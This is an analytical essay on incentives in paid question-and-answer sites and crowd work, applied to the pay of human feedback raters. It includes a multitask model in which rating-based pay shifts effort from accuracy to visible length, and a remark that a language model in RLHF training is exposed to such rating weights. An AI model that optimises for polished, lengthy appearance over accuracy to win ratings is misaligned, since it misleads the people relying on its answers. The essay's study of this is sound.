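It is also unclear how easily answerers could find out who tipped. According to Regner, they could type an asker's user name into a search form and see that person's earlier questions with the prices and tips, but Edelman writes that the site's search did not make this easy. Answerers at least remembered some regulars. Chen and colleagues quote an answerer thanking a customer for "another one of your interesting questions".

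### Why promised tips did nothing

Regner's findings are compatible with the null result in the price experiment. Every promise in the experiment came from an unknown asker, and in Regner's data a record of tipping had no positive effect until the asker had built up some history. Unlike making a promise, building a record of ten tips requires the asker to spend money.

The experiment was also too small to detect an effect the size of the 90 words that Regner found. Given its margin of error, a promised $10 tip could have shortened an answer by about 250 words or lengthened it by almost 600.

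A better test would use two user names for several months, tipping reliably from one and never from the other, and assign similar questions to them at random. If the reliable tipper got better answers, the tipping record must have caused the difference.

### Three reasons for a good reputation to go with good answers

Answerers also had public track records, and in Chen's experiment those with higher reputation scores gave better answers. They may have been afraid of losing their scores, they may have earned high scores because they were better answerers, or they may have chosen questions that suited them. Edelman found that specialists received higher ratings, which makes the last explanation plausible.

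Two experiments would help to separate these explanations.

| Explanation | If the site stopped showing and using scores | If the site assigned questions at random |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of losing the score | Answers get worse | Link remains |
| Better people earn it | Answers stay the same | Link remains |
| Better choice of questions | Answers stay much the same | Link weakens |

Neither test fully isolates one explanation. For example, an answerer with no score to protect might also choose questions less carefully. All three explanations could be partly true, in which case the experiments would show how much each contributes.

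No study of Google Answers ran either experiment, but the site's archive allows a weaker test. Fear of a bad rating should matter most to people with short records. An answerer with ten ratings averaging 4.6 stars who then gets one star drops to about 4.3, whereas after a thousand ratings the average would fall by less than 0.01. If fear were the main motive, answerers should have put in less effort as they accumulated ratings. The evidence is mixed. Chen's team found that experienced answerers wrote slightly shorter answers of the same quality, while Edelman found that they wrote longer ones and got better ratings. Answerers also get better at the job with experience, which could hide a drop in effort. And a long record gave only partial protection, since the site displayed the rating of every past answer and Google could dismiss people for bad ones.

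The closure of Google Answers is a weak source of another test of whether reputation affects answer quality. A score on the site lost most of its value once the site was about to shut, but answerers spent those last weeks working through old questions that nobody had wanted earlier, so any drop in quality could have come from the questions.

The market studies therefore can't show how much worse the answers would have been without the scores.

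### Comments and other social rewards

Answerers received comments from other users as well as money and stars. Rafaeli, Raban and Ravid found that price and tips did not fully explain how much people took part, and that these free comments explained some of the rest. An earlier draft, *Social and Economic Incentives in Google Answers*, attributed part of the effect to star ratings as well.

Raban (2008), in *The incentive structure in an online information market*, used four years of data on 523 answerers and about 52,000 answers. The expectation of a tip was the best predictor of how much someone took part. The next-best predictors were comments and ratings for frequent answerers, and price followed by comments for occasional ones.

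These are correlations, and an interesting question might attract both commenters and answerers without either group influencing the other. They also concern how many questions people answered, not how well they answered them. Still, it makes sense that people who spent a lot of time on the site came to care about the other people there. Some of that motivation would disappear in a job where nobody else responds to the work.

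### Fenda and Whale

On later sites, the answerer set the price. Fenda, a Chinese app launched in May 2016, let users question a particular person, often a doctor, an entrepreneur or a film star. The answerer replied with a voice message of up to a minute, and the asker got a refund if no reply came within 48 hours. Anyone else could pay one yuan ($0.14) to listen to the answer. Fenda took 10% of that, and the asker and the answerer split the rest equally. Whale, launched in the United States that September, worked in much the same way but used video.

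*Analyzing Payment-Driven Targeted Q&A Systems* (Jan, Wang and colleagues, 2018) covers 212,082 answers from Fenda and 9,199 from Whale. The 4,370 users whom Fenda's staff had verified as experts wrote 81% of its answers and brought in 95% of the money. The top earner, the businessman Sicong Wang, charged $500 a question and drew an average of 9,484 listeners to each answer. At that rate, an asker's half of the listening fees came to about $600 after commission, more than the question had cost.

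On Fenda, answerers with more followers and listeners charged more. Those who charged more did not reply any faster, and experts were slower than ordinary users. The refund deadline seems to have influenced reply speed more than price did, since only 0.7% of answers came after it. Competition may also have made replies faster. When Fenda let experts compete for a reward on medical and legal questions, answers took 4.4 hours on average, compared with 10.4 hours on the main service. Jan and colleagues did not measure whether answers were correct, so the study can't show whether famous or expensive people gave better ones.

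Fenda gave askers a share of the listening fees to encourage interesting questions, and 40% of questions earned the asker a profit. But some users turned asking into a business. Jan and colleagues found 111 "bounty hunters", about 0.13% of askers, who had each posted more than 100 questions and together posted 11% of all questions.

The bounty hunters asked cheaper experts because those questions were profitable on average. An asker kept about 6.3 cents per listener. The experts the bounty hunters chose charged an average of $0.80 and drew 15.5 listeners, so each question made a profit of about 18 cents. Other experts charged $2.49 and drew 23 listeners, so each question lost about a dollar. The most active bounty hunter asked more than 1,300 questions in two months and made $194.

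Other users appear to have worked in pairs. One person answered 435 questions, 309 of them from one asker who never questioned anyone else. The price was low, which kept Fenda's commission down, and the stream of questions made the answerer look popular. The answerer earned about $690 in all and the asker $244, at the expense of listeners who may have taken the activity as a sign of quality.

Bounty hunters did not appear on Whale, where most askers earned nothing because listeners could pay with free coins. Whale was far smaller, so this is only weak evidence that sharing the fee with askers created the problem. Both kinds of gaming worked because Fenda paid for attention, which people can attract without improving the answers.

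### Jisiklog

A Korean service called Jisiklog came closer to the work that feedback raters do. People sent questions by text message and paid about $0.20 for an answer. Whoever picked up a question had three minutes to reply, plus one more on request, and earned about $0.08. Since every answer earned the same amount, the company had to control quality by other means.

It did so by keeping a record of each person's work and attaching privileges to it. Experienced workers, called experts, checked beginners' answers before the company sent them out and earned about $0.02 per check. Experts' own answers went straight to the asker. To become an expert, a worker had to reach level 20 and then, within one week, answer at least ten questions, have 90% of the answers accepted and receive no objections.

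Workers with a good enough record could still object to any answer, and the experts voted on the objection. If it succeeded, the answerer lost about $0.10 to the objector. If it failed, the objector paid the answerer about $0.165. The higher penalty discouraged frivolous complaints, though one worker reported filing more than 6,000 objections, mostly about travel directions.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing Crowd Workers in Mobile Pay-for-Answer Q&A*, examined 18.8 million questions and answers and surveyed 245 of the workers. Respondents could choose more than one motive, and about 70% chose money, 30% fun and 26% learning. Few chose raising their level (3.7%), becoming an expert (4.1%) or appearing on the leaderboard (1.7%). The respondents were mainly students and found the survey on the workers' own community site, so the sample may leave out people who worked only for money.

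This seems very different from Google Answers, where comments and ratings seemed to matter to the regulars. Lee and colleagues suggest that Jisiklog's time limits and short messages left little room for social life. The survey may also understate the importance of status, because being an expert brought paid checking work and so counted partly as a way to earn money. When the company made it easier to gain levels, the monthly dropout rate among the busiest 1% of workers fell from 45% to 37%. It had fallen from 65% to 40% after an earlier pay rise. But the rate varied a good deal anyway, and there was no comparison group to show what would have happened without the changes.

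### What a private record can do

A company can keep a private record of a feedback rater's past work and use it much as Jisiklog did, to decide whose judgements need checking and who should check them. Unlike Google Answers, the company also hands out the work, so it can assign tasks at random and give the same task to several raters. Raters then can't build a good record by picking easy tasks.

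The record is less useful as an incentive. A public score on Google Answers could bring in customers who asked for an answerer by name, and anyone could read the work behind it. After the site closed, some of its Researchers set up a similar paid service called Uclue, and customers could still read their old answers online. A rater can't show a private record to another employer unless the company agrees. It is worth only what the company gives in return, such as better-paid tasks or steadier work. It gives raters no reason to take more care unless they know what those rewards are and expect to stay long enough to receive them.

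Public records also let sellers judge buyers. If Regner is right, answerers worked harder for askers whose records showed they had paid for extra effort before. A rater who can't see how the company has treated careful workers has to take a promised bonus on trust, as an answerer does when a new user promises a tip.

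## What satisfaction ratings measured

Stars and tips encourage good work only if the people who give them can recognise it. On Google Answers, askers gave the stars and tips, but they had come to the site because they didn't know the answer. Edelman compared their stars and tips with features of the answers that a program could count. In their price experiment, Chen, Ho and Kim used trained judges rather than askers' ratings.

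### What earned stars and tips

Edelman's data covered 43,262 questions posted between April 2002 and November 2003, of which 534 people had answered 24,290. Edelman recorded each answer's length in characters, its number of web links and the minutes between the question and the answer. Edelman also counted how many questions the answerer had answered before, and scored their specialisation as ten minus the number of subject categories in their last ten answers. Someone who had stayed in one category therefore scored nine.

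| Difference | Chance of five stars, in percentage points | Average tip |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 more characters | +0.10 | +$0.12 |
| One more link, at the same length | −0.10 | +$0.015 |
| One more day of waiting | −1.0 | no estimate |
| Ten more earlier answers | +0.28 | +$0.025 |
| One more point of specialisation | +4.8 | +$0.19 |

Longer answers earned slightly higher ratings. A typical answer had more than 4,200 characters, and each additional 1,000 raised the chance of getting at least four stars by 0.08 percentage points. At that rate, tripling the length of a typical answer would have raised the chance by about 0.7 percentage points. With so many answers in the data, even a difference this small is statistically significant. Ratings also had little room to rise, because 97% of those Edelman counted were four stars or higher.

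Tips rose more clearly with length, but only by 12 cents per 1,000 characters. That is roughly 9% of the average tip, which was about $1.37 if answers without a tip count as zero. Edelman estimates that a newcomer earned about $7.61 an hour, so 12 cents was the pay for just under a minute's work. That is too little time to research and write 1,000 characters but enough to paste them in, and Edelman notes that many long answers owed their length to extended quotations from linked pages. The 12 cents may also be an overestimate, because it doesn't account for the question's price, and expensive questions drew both longer answers and bigger tips.

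Experienced answerers received higher ratings and tips. To check whether this was because poor answerers gave up, Edelman looked at everyone's first ten answers. People who went on to answer more had not started with higher ratings than those who stopped, which suggests that answerers learned on the job. Within those first ten, each answer was on average about 93 characters longer than the one before. Edelman writes that even people who soon quit wrote longer answers over time, but the estimates for that group are too imprecise to establish this. The figures also don't show whether answerers were learning to answer well or to please askers.

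Specialisation had the largest effect on ratings and tips, but the market discouraged it. Each extra point on the specialisation scale brought 19 cents more in tips but was associated with questions priced about 40 cents lower, which cost the answerer 30 cents after Google's commission. Before tips, specialists also earned about 45 cents less per hour for each point because they passed up well-paid questions in other fields. Edelman suggested that Google could improve answers by making people stay within their own categories.

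### The missing five-star ratings

One of Edelman's figures is almost certainly wrong if it is meant to describe what askers thought. Edelman reports, in both the text and the histogram of ratings, that only 1.4% of rated answers received five stars, while 66.6% received four and a half. The histogram implies an average of about 4.33, but Hsieh and colleagues give the site's average as 4.63.

In the complete archive, Regner found a median rating of five both before and after Google introduced tipping. Askers rated 3,581 answers in the first six months, so at least 1,791 of those must have had five stars for the median to be five. Edelman's data cover the same six months and another year, but the histogram contains only 343 fives.

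It also contains too many ratings. Edelman counts 24,225 rated answers out of 24,290 (99.7%), whereas Regner found that askers rated about 58% of answers before tipping began and 63% afterwards.

The histogram probably shows the answerer's average rating, rounded down to the nearest half star, rather than the score for that answer. An answerer with an average of 4.7 would then appear as 4.5, and only someone with a perfect record would appear as a five. That would explain the half stars, the scarcity of fives and the almost complete coverage.

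It's less clear whether the regressions have the same fault. If they do, they understate the effect of length on askers' ratings, because a single answer hardly changes an answerer's average. But a gain of 4.8 percentage points for each point of specialisation makes little sense if only 1.4% of answers got five stars, so the regressions may have used the right scores. The tips avoid this problem because each was for a single answer, and they also suggest that askers paid very little for length.

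### Choosing the best answer

Length counted for more on Yahoo! Answers. As Chen and colleagues note, Adamic and colleagues could predict from length alone, with about 62% accuracy, whether the asker had chosen a reply as the "best answer". They used equal numbers of chosen and unchosen replies from the programming, marriage and wrestling sections, so guessing would have been right half the time. Adding the number of competing replies and the answerer's record raised the accuracy to between 69% and 73%.

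The two sites may differ because they asked for different kinds of judgement. An asker on Google Answers rated a single answer and could give it five stars without comparing it to others. An asker on Yahoo had to choose one reply over the others, so a mild preference for longer replies could determine the choice. Feedback raters who compare responses make the same kind of choice, so the tiny effect of length on star ratings is weak evidence that length has little effect on comparisons.

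A longer reply may deserve to win. Adamic's team judged the replies to samples of questions about programming, cancer and celebrities, and mostly agreed with the choice of best answer. They also cite an earlier study of the comments askers left when choosing, in which only 17% of choices were based on content, such as accuracy or detail, and 33% on agreement, emotional support and the like. So askers could choose the right reply for reasons that had little to do with its accuracy.

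*Predictors of high‐quality answers*, an analysis of 1,600 question-and-answer pairs from the same site, found that high quality was strongly associated with completeness and accuracy but only weakly with length. Replies that cover everything the asker wanted to know tend to be longer, so length may have been largely a proxy for completeness.

### Sixteen trained judges

For the price experiment, Chen and colleagues wanted a measure of quality that did not depend on the customer, so they recruited sixteen graduate students at the University of Michigan. The students had all taken a course in library reference work, in which each answered 12 to 15 real questions from the public. The researchers borrowed their procedure from studies of how journals review manuscripts, which had found that overall scores were more consistent when reviewers were trained, when they scored several specific qualities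 before giving an overall score, and when editors averaged the scores of more than one reviewer.

The judges first scored two practice answers and explained their scores to one another. This was meant to help each judge clarify their own standards, and the coordinators told them they did not need to agree. Each judge then scored 100 answers in a different random order. The researchers hid the price, the answerer's name and the reputation score. Each answer received scores from eight of the sixteen judges.

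For each one, a judge first rated the difficulty of the question and then marked agreement, from one to five, with seven statements:

- The answer addressed the question.
- It was thorough.
- Its sources were credible.
- Its links were relevant.
- It summarised the sources.
- It kept to pertinent information.
- It was clear and well organised.

Only then did the judge give an overall score from one to five, which is the figure that the researchers used.

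None of the seven statements was about whether the answer was true. A judge who knew or suspected that a claim was false could lower the overall score, but the form didn't require anyone to check. The judges also had little time to check. Their instructions said that careful rating took seven to ten minutes per answer, but they finished sessions of 20 to 25 answers within two hours, an average of at most six minutes each. They had no financial reason to rush, because the researchers paid a flat $15 an hour and capped the number of answers per day to prevent fatigue.

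Chen and colleagues measured how far the judges agreed using a reliability coefficient. It estimates how much of the variation in the judges' combined scores comes from differences between the answers rather than disagreement or chance. For overall quality, it was 0.77 for the set that contained the experimental answers and 0.72 for the other set. The researchers quote the usual rule of thumb that anything above 0.75 is excellent and 0.40 to 0.75 is fair to good.

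Those figures describe eight judges together. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result about averaging scores, connects the reliability of eight judges, *R*, to the reliability of one, *r*:

*R* = 8*r* / (1 + 7*r*)

Solving for *r* gives about 0.30 when *R* is 0.77 and 0.24 when it is 0.72. Differences between answers that the judges agreed on therefore explain at most 30% of the variation in a single judge's scores. The judges had relevant training and scored full written answers against a list of criteria. A buyer who collects one opinion per answer can expect it to be noisy, even from a conscientious judge.

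### Did the askers and the judges agree?

Chen and colleagues compared the judges' scores with the askers' star ratings for the 125 answers they had drawn at random from the archive. They regressed the median judge's score on the asker's rating and found a coefficient of 0.847 and an R-squared of 0.93. R-squared normally measures the share of the variation in one quantity that another accounts for, so 0.93 looks like near-perfect agreement.

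The R-squared probably overstates how closely the judges' scores tracked the askers' ratings. The researchers conclude from the coefficient of 0.847 that the judges were harsher than the askers. A coefficient below one shows this only if the regression line has to pass through zero, so that the predicted judge's score is 0.847 times the number of stars, or about 4.2 for five stars. But forcing the line through zero changes what R-squared means. Statistical software then usually measures variation from zero instead of from the average, which makes R-squared high whenever both sets of scores are well above zero and fairly tightly bunched.

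Four imaginary answers show how far this can go.

| Answer | Asker's stars | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 3 |

The asker's stars did not predict which answers the judge preferred. The judge gave a four and a three to the two five-star answers, and also a four and a three to the two four-star answers. The correlation and the ordinary R-squared are both zero, but R-squared is 0.97 when the regression line is forced through zero.

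The reliability figures also count against reading 0.93 in the usual way, as the share of variation explained. If only 72% to 77% of the variation in the judges' combined scores reflected real differences between answers, even a perfect measure of those differences should not have explained 93% of it. Single ratings from askers, most of them four or five stars, could hardly have done better.

So the comparison supports the claim that the judges were stricter, but doesn't show whether the two groups ranked the answers alike. A rank correlation between stars and judges' scores would have been more useful.

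The judges in the price experiment preferred the work of answerers with higher average ratings, which is better evidence that stars carried some information about quality. Averaging over dozens of customers reduces the effect of individual moods and misunderstandings, so the average can be informative even if one rating reveals little about one answer.

### Silence, courtesy and unchecked facts

Averaging doesn't remove errors that all run in the same direction, and several things on Google Answers probably pushed ratings up. More than a third of answers had no rating. Regner found that frequent askers and people who had requested a clarification were more likely to leave a rating, while people who had paid more for their question were less likely to. The average therefore gave extra weight to regular customers.

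The site's design also encouraged satisfied askers to leave ratings. An asker who wanted to tip had to enter a star rating first, and 37% of the ratings given after tipping began came with a tip. In Regner's data, the average rating rose from 4.39 to 4.66 between the two periods. Better answers could explain the rise, but so could ratings from grateful customers who would not otherwise have left one.

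Nobody knows what the askers who left no rating thought. If they would have given three stars on average, including them would lower the later average from 4.66 to about 4.05. They may equally have been satisfied but too busy to rate.

A similar gap appears on WebMD's medical question site, where readers voted on whether an answer was helpful. In the data for *More than Words in Medical Question-and-Answer Sites*, only 16,726 of 34,894 answers had any votes. Longer answers were more likely to get votes, and their share of favourable votes was higher by roughly two percentage points for each standard deviation of length.

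Courtesy also affects ratings. Hsieh and colleagues warned that askers may rate generously to stay on good terms with people whose help they will want again. On Google Answers, regular customers who asked for an answerer by name had this reason to be generous. *Self-presentation and the value of information in Q&A websites* (2009) treats ratings and tips there as products of the social exchange between asker and answerer. If that is right, a friendly answer could earn a higher rating or a larger tip than a curt one with the same facts.

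The wording of a scale can affect the average rating. Google Answers described five stars as "great", whereas Mahalo called three stars "good" and reserved five for answers that went "above and beyond". An asker who was simply satisfied therefore had reason to choose a lower number on Mahalo, where the average was about 3.8. Mahalo's answers may well have been worse too.

The hardest problem is that most askers could not check the answers they had bought. In one of the library questions from the price experiment, the asker believed that a bank in Columbus, Ohio, had introduced the first cash machine and wanted to know the date. An answer with a date and a few details would have looked satisfactory whether or not the belief was correct, while an answer that contradicted it might have seemed unhelpful. Askers could easily see whether a reply was prompt, polite, detailed and full of links. Some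 would have discovered a factual mistake later, when they used the answer, but they could rate it as soon as it arrived.

### Paying by rating when a job has two parts

If ratings reflect some parts of a job better than others, paying people by their ratings can make the work worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom set out the standard model of this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). Earlier models of performance pay dealt mostly with how to get more effort from an agent, while theirs also covers how the agent divides that effort among tasks when the principal can measure some of them better than others.

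A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows how it works. An answerer has ten units of effort to divide between accuracy, *a*, and visible length, *l*. Each further unit spent on either brings less than the one before, which the square roots in these formulas represent:

Value to the asker = 3√*a* + √*l*

Rating = √*a* + 3√*l*

Accuracy is worth three times as much to the asker as length, but the rating reverses these weights because the asker sees length at once and rarely notices an error.

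To give the asker the most value, the answerer should shift effort from length to accuracy until one more unit would add the same value in either place. That happens when √*a* is three times √*l*, or nine units of accuracy to one of length. To get the highest rating, the answerer should spend nine units on length for every one on accuracy.

| Basis of pay | Accuracy | Length | Rating | Value to the asker |
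|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee, full effort | 9 | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Rating | 1 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Rating by an asker who checks some facts | 5 | 5 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Flat fee, little effort | 3.24 | 0.36 | 3.6 | 6 |

Under a flat fee, the answerer earns the same however they divide their effort between accuracy and length, so they may as well divide it as the asker wants. Once pay depends on the rating, the answerer moves eight units of effort from accuracy to length. The rating rises from 6 to 10 while the answer's value falls from 10 to 6, and an asker who looked only at the ratings would think the new scheme was a success.

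Raising the bonus doesn't fix how the answerer divides effort. It might persuade the answerer to work more, but nine-tenths of the extra effort would still go into making the answer longer. The answerer would have to put in almost 28 units of effort to give the asker what ten units provided under the flat fee.

Better measurement helps. In the third row of the table, the asker checks enough facts that accuracy and length count equally in the rating, with a weight of two each. The answerer then splits effort evenly between the two, and the asker recovers most of the lost value.

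Answerers paid a flat fee may not work hard. In the last row, one who divides their effort well does only 3.6 units of work but is as useful as someone who does ten units in pursuit of a high rating. This result depends on the invented weights. If ratings followed value more closely, a much smaller drop in effort would make paying by rating the better choice.

Holmstrom and Milgrom used this reasoning to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers who would respond to a bonus. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* gives the example of teachers. A bonus for test scores draws effort away from whatever the tests leave out, so a school may do better to pay a salary. It can also split the job, paying a bonus to a teacher who concentrates on the tested subject and a salary to a colleague who does the rest.

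Pay on Google Answers was closer to a flat fee than to payment by rating, because the stars did not change the fee and most answers earned no tip. This limited the damage misleading ratings could do to any single answer, although answerers who cared about their public score or feared dismissal had more at stake.

Edelman's small estimates for length don't rule out the problem. In the model, people divide their effort between length and accuracy according to the relative rewards. Twelve cents for 1,000 characters is a weak incentive, but the reward for checking a fact may have been even weaker if askers seldom noticed errors. Neither Edelman nor Regner measured how many more stars or tips a correct answer earned than a wrong one.

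The study's judges earned a flat hourly wage, which is the better choice under the economic model when good work is hard to measure. A language model in RLHF training has no equivalent of a flat wage, so how the rating weighs different qualities matters much more for it than for a Google Answers Researcher.

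## How pay affects the work of feedback raters

Feedback rating resembles crowd work, in which a company splits a large job into small tasks and pays strangers online to do them. Researchers have studied crowd workers' pay since at least 2009, mostly on Mechanical Turk. An employer there posts a task at a fixed price, reviews the finished work and may reject it without paying. A rejection also lowers the worker's approval rating, the share of their past tasks that employers accepted.

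Nearly all of these experiments used tasks with right answers, such as finding spelling mistakes, because the researchers needed to tell whether better pay produced better work. A preference comparison often has no right answer, so the results only partly apply to feedback raters.

### Paying more for each task

Mason and Watts paid workers different amounts to put images in order and to find words. Higher pay led workers to do more work but not better work, according to the summary in *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments*. Mason and Watts attributed this to anchoring, in which workers on a higher rate came to believe that their work was worth more and so felt no better rewarded than workers on a lower one. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013) also discusses this explanation. In Mason and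 Watts's experiments, paying for a completed quota brought better work for less money than paying by the piece.

Price had no detectable effect on quality in the Google Answers experiment either, and hidden effort can explain both results.

According to *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015), Shaw, Horton and Daniel Chen compared fourteen ways of motivating workers and found little difference in the quality of the work. Four of them tied pay to performance. Two of those judged the work against an objective standard and two against other workers' answers, and each pair had one scheme that promised a reward for good work and one that threatened a penalty for bad work. Only the penalty for disagreeing with other workers made a statistically significant difference. This is weak evidence that it matters whether pay is framed as a reward or a penalty, because if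 none of the four schemes worked, at least one would still pass the usual significance test about 19% of the time.

### When bonuses improved the work

Ho and colleagues suspected that earlier bonuses had been too small to notice. Shaw's team had offered three cents on top of thirty.

In the researchers' own first experiment, 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers proofread an article of 500 to 700 words for $0.50. The researchers had inserted 20 spelling mistakes so they could count how many each worker found. After accepting the job, some workers learned that they would earn another $1 if they found 75% of the mistakes that other workers had found. Others learned that they would get the extra $1 regardless, and a control group heard nothing about a bonus.

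Workers who had to earn the bonus and workers who got the extra dollar unconditionally both found 1.3 more mistakes on average than the control group. The conditional bonus was cheaper, with an average total payment of $0.97 compared with $1.50.

The success of the unconditional dollar seems to contradict Mason and Watts, but another part of the experiment helps to explain it. The researchers told half of the workers that they would receive their base pay if they found a single mistake, and the first mistake was in the opening lines. In the control group, workers with this guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes than workers without it. Workers without the guarantee had apparently been careful partly because they feared that their work would be rejected.

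Ho and colleagues add this fear to the standard model of hidden effort. In their version, a worker chooses the quality *q* that gives the highest value of

*U(q) = p × P(base | q) + b × P(bonus | q) − c(q)*

Here *p* is the base pay, *b* is the bonus and *c(q)* is the burden of working at quality *q*. The two probabilities are the worker's own guesses about how likely each payment is. Suppose a worker thinks careful proofreading raises the chance of acceptance from 80% to 98%. The extra care is worth 9 cents to the worker when $0.50 is at stake and 27 cents when $1.50 is at stake.

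A bigger flat payment can lead workers to take more care when they aren't sure what the employer will accept. Ho and colleagues suggest that earlier studies missed this effect because their tasks were easy or their instructions had already settled workers' beliefs about how much work was enough.

In further experiments with the same proofreading task, the researchers varied the terms of the bonus. A five-cent bonus did not improve the work, and workers found about 1.4 more mistakes for each extra dollar. This would explain why Yin and colleagues found that the size of a bonus affected neither quality nor effort. Their smallest bonus was four cents on a base of one cent, which may already have been enough to get workers' full effort, and they had no group without a bonus for comparison.

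Asking for 75% of the mistakes that others had found worked about as well as asking for 25%. Asking for 100% produced no reliable improvement, perhaps because some workers gave up. Workers who had to find "at least 5" mistakes found 1.9 fewer than workers who had to find 25% of what others had found, although 25% of 20 mistakes is also five. The workers given a percentage didn't know how many mistakes there were, and may have worked harder because they couldn't tell when they had done enough.

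Bonuses helped with some tasks but not others. The table covers the four tasks that Ho and colleagues tried, each with a $0.50 base payment and a $1 bonus.

| Task | Did workers who spent longer do better? | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | Yes, 0.42 more mistakes found per minute | 1.3 more mistakes found |
| Spotting differences in 20 pairs of images | Yes, 0.17 more pairs right per minute | More pairs right than under any flat payment |
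| Reading handwriting | No reliable link | No reliable effect |
| Transcribing accented speech | No reliable link | No effect |

Workers without a bonus already read 95.2% of the handwritten words correctly, which left little room for improvement. In the speech task, workers got only 75.4% of the words right, but listening harder doesn't help someone who can't make out an accent. Ho and colleagues conclude that bonuses work when a task is "effort-responsive", meaning more effort produces better work. They advise employers to run a small trial at flat pay and see whether people who take longer do better.

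The conclusion is plausible but rests on four tasks. The trial could also be misleading, because conscientious people may be both slower and more accurate without the extra time causing the accuracy.

How much effort helps a feedback rater probably depends on the prompt. If one of two answers gives a wrong date for a treaty, a rater who spends three minutes looking it up will judge better than one who doesn't. If the prompt asks for a poem about autumn, a rater may know which poem they prefer after one reading. The company also can't run the recommended trial with poems, because it has no measure of quality to compare with the time raters spend.

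### Clear instructions and the answer key

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, compared a bonus with better instructions. They asked 307 people on Prolific, a site that recruits paid study participants, to judge whether each building entrance in 100 photographs was barrier-free for a wheelchair user. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three sets of instructions and, separately, pay with or without a bonus. To earn the £3 bonus, a person had to be right on eight of ten randomly chosen photographs.

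| Group | Share of photographs labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 78.2% |
| Bonus | 80.1% |
| Vague standard | 74.9% |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% |
| Full rules | 85.6% |

The bonus raised accuracy by about two percentage points, but when the three instruction groups were analysed separately, the gain was statistically significant only for people given the full rules. People who could earn the bonus also took 27% longer over each photograph, or about 67 seconds longer over the whole task. Someone who was already right 78.2% of the time had about a 62% chance of earning it. Raising accuracy to 80.1% would have increased that chance to about 68%, so the extra minute would have added around 17 pence to their expected pay.

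It is unclear how large the bonus was relative to base pay. The paper gives base pay as £4.50 for the study, which took less than five minutes on average, but the instructions to participants gave it as £4.50 per hour. The bonus was two-thirds of base pay if the £4.50 covered the whole study, and more than eight times base pay if it was an hourly rate.

Full rules improved accuracy far more than money did, but part of that gain comes from how the researchers defined a correct answer. One of them had labelled the photographs using the full rules, which required, for instance, that a ramp have a handrail. People in the vague group had to judge whether a wheelchair user could get in without help, so someone who reasonably accepted a gentle ramp without a handrail would have been marked wrong under a rule they had never seen.

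A company that wants labels to follow its own definition should write that definition down. Guidelines for preference comparisons are harder to write because the company may want the rater's own opinion. The more precisely the guidelines describe the better answer, the more the ratings will reflect the views of the people who wrote them instead of the raters' views.

### Few experiments on judging model answers

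Hardly any published experiments randomly vary the pay of people who judge language-model answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* comes closest. Its 90 participants, recruited on Prolific, each chose the safer answer in nine pairs of model answers. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half their base pay by getting two check questions right. The researchers varied only the type of check question, so the experiment can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

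The comparisons were also easier than many that raters face. The researchers kept only pairs where a reward model was more than 90% confident in the original human choice, so that they could treat that choice as correct. In one pair, a user asked how to smuggle weapons through customs. One answer suggested hiding them in a car exhaust, and the other advised against it.

*ChatBench* (2025), which had people answer questions with a chatbot's help, ran one pilot without a bonus for correct answers and a second with a small one. Conversations were slightly longer in the second, and the researchers thought the bonus encouraged people to try a little harder, but the results changed little overall. Participants used a model's answers rather than rating them, and their questions had right answers.

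*Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviews studies of people making decisions with AI assistance and finds that researchers mostly set participants' pay by rule of thumb and rarely explain how they chose the amount. Of the papers reviewed, 47 described both base pay and a bonus, and 41 described only base pay. Researchers who paid for performance most often measured it by accuracy, which is not possible in a study of open-ended preferences.

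A direct test would randomly assign raters to ordinary pay, higher pay or a bonus. Researchers could plant factual errors in some of the more polished answers and count how often each group noticed them. This would show how pay affects fact-checking, but not how it affects judgements of style or tone.

### What current pay rules reward

Companies publish little about how they pay feedback raters, and much of the public evidence comes from journalists and from related kinds of work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite press reports that large AI companies hire through outside vendors, which charge far more than they pay the workers, and that some platforms have tens of thousands of workers. Laux and colleagues cite a 2023 report that OpenAI had outsourced the labelling of violent and abusive texts to workers in Kenya who earned less than $2 an hour. Those workers were labelling text for a safety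 system, and the figure doesn't establish what people earn for comparing answers today.

Older data from Mechanical Turk show why an average rate can mislead. For *Data Driven Analysis of Workers Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Hara, Adams and colleagues recorded 2,676 workers doing 3.8 million tasks. The average employer paid more than $11 an hour, but the median worker earned about $2 because low-paying employers posted far more of the work.

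The next table lists common ways to pay and manage raters, and the behaviour each would encourage in someone who cared only about money.

| Rule | What it rewards | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | Spending time on the job | Slow work, unless someone checks output |
| Pay per task | Speed | Less reading and checking |
| Time limit on each task | Quick decisions | Reliance on first impressions |
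| Entry test | Doing well on the test | No reason for care afterwards |
| Higher rates for volume | Completing large batches | Less care with each item |
| Higher rates for specialists | Having scarce knowledge | No extra reason to use it |
| Bonus for passing checks | Care with whatever the company checks | Neglect of the rest |
| Removal for low scores | Caution and matching the reviewer | Fewer honest minority opinions |

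A payment scheme from November 2026 shows how precisely pay tied to volume can steer people. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) tests language models on exam questions in many languages, and its organisers offered contributors either money or co-authorship for question-and-answer pairs. The basic rate was $0.50 a pair for a contribution of 300 to 500 pairs, rising in steps to $0.70 for more than 1,200. Each higher rate applied to the whole contribution, so before any extras, 500 pairs earned $250 and 501 earned $300.60. The 501st pair therefore added $50.60. Beyond 2,000 pairs, the organisers paid only $50 for each additional thousand, or five cents a pair.

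A contributor to *INCLUDE-2.0* with 480 pairs had a strong reason to find 21 more, and one with 2,000 had a strong reason to stop. The payment formula included extras for difficult source documents and for covering several subjects, but nothing for accuracy. Contributors copied existing exam questions, whose answers others can check. The same formula would be riskier for preference comparisons, because a rater can produce an extra thousand by clicking at random.

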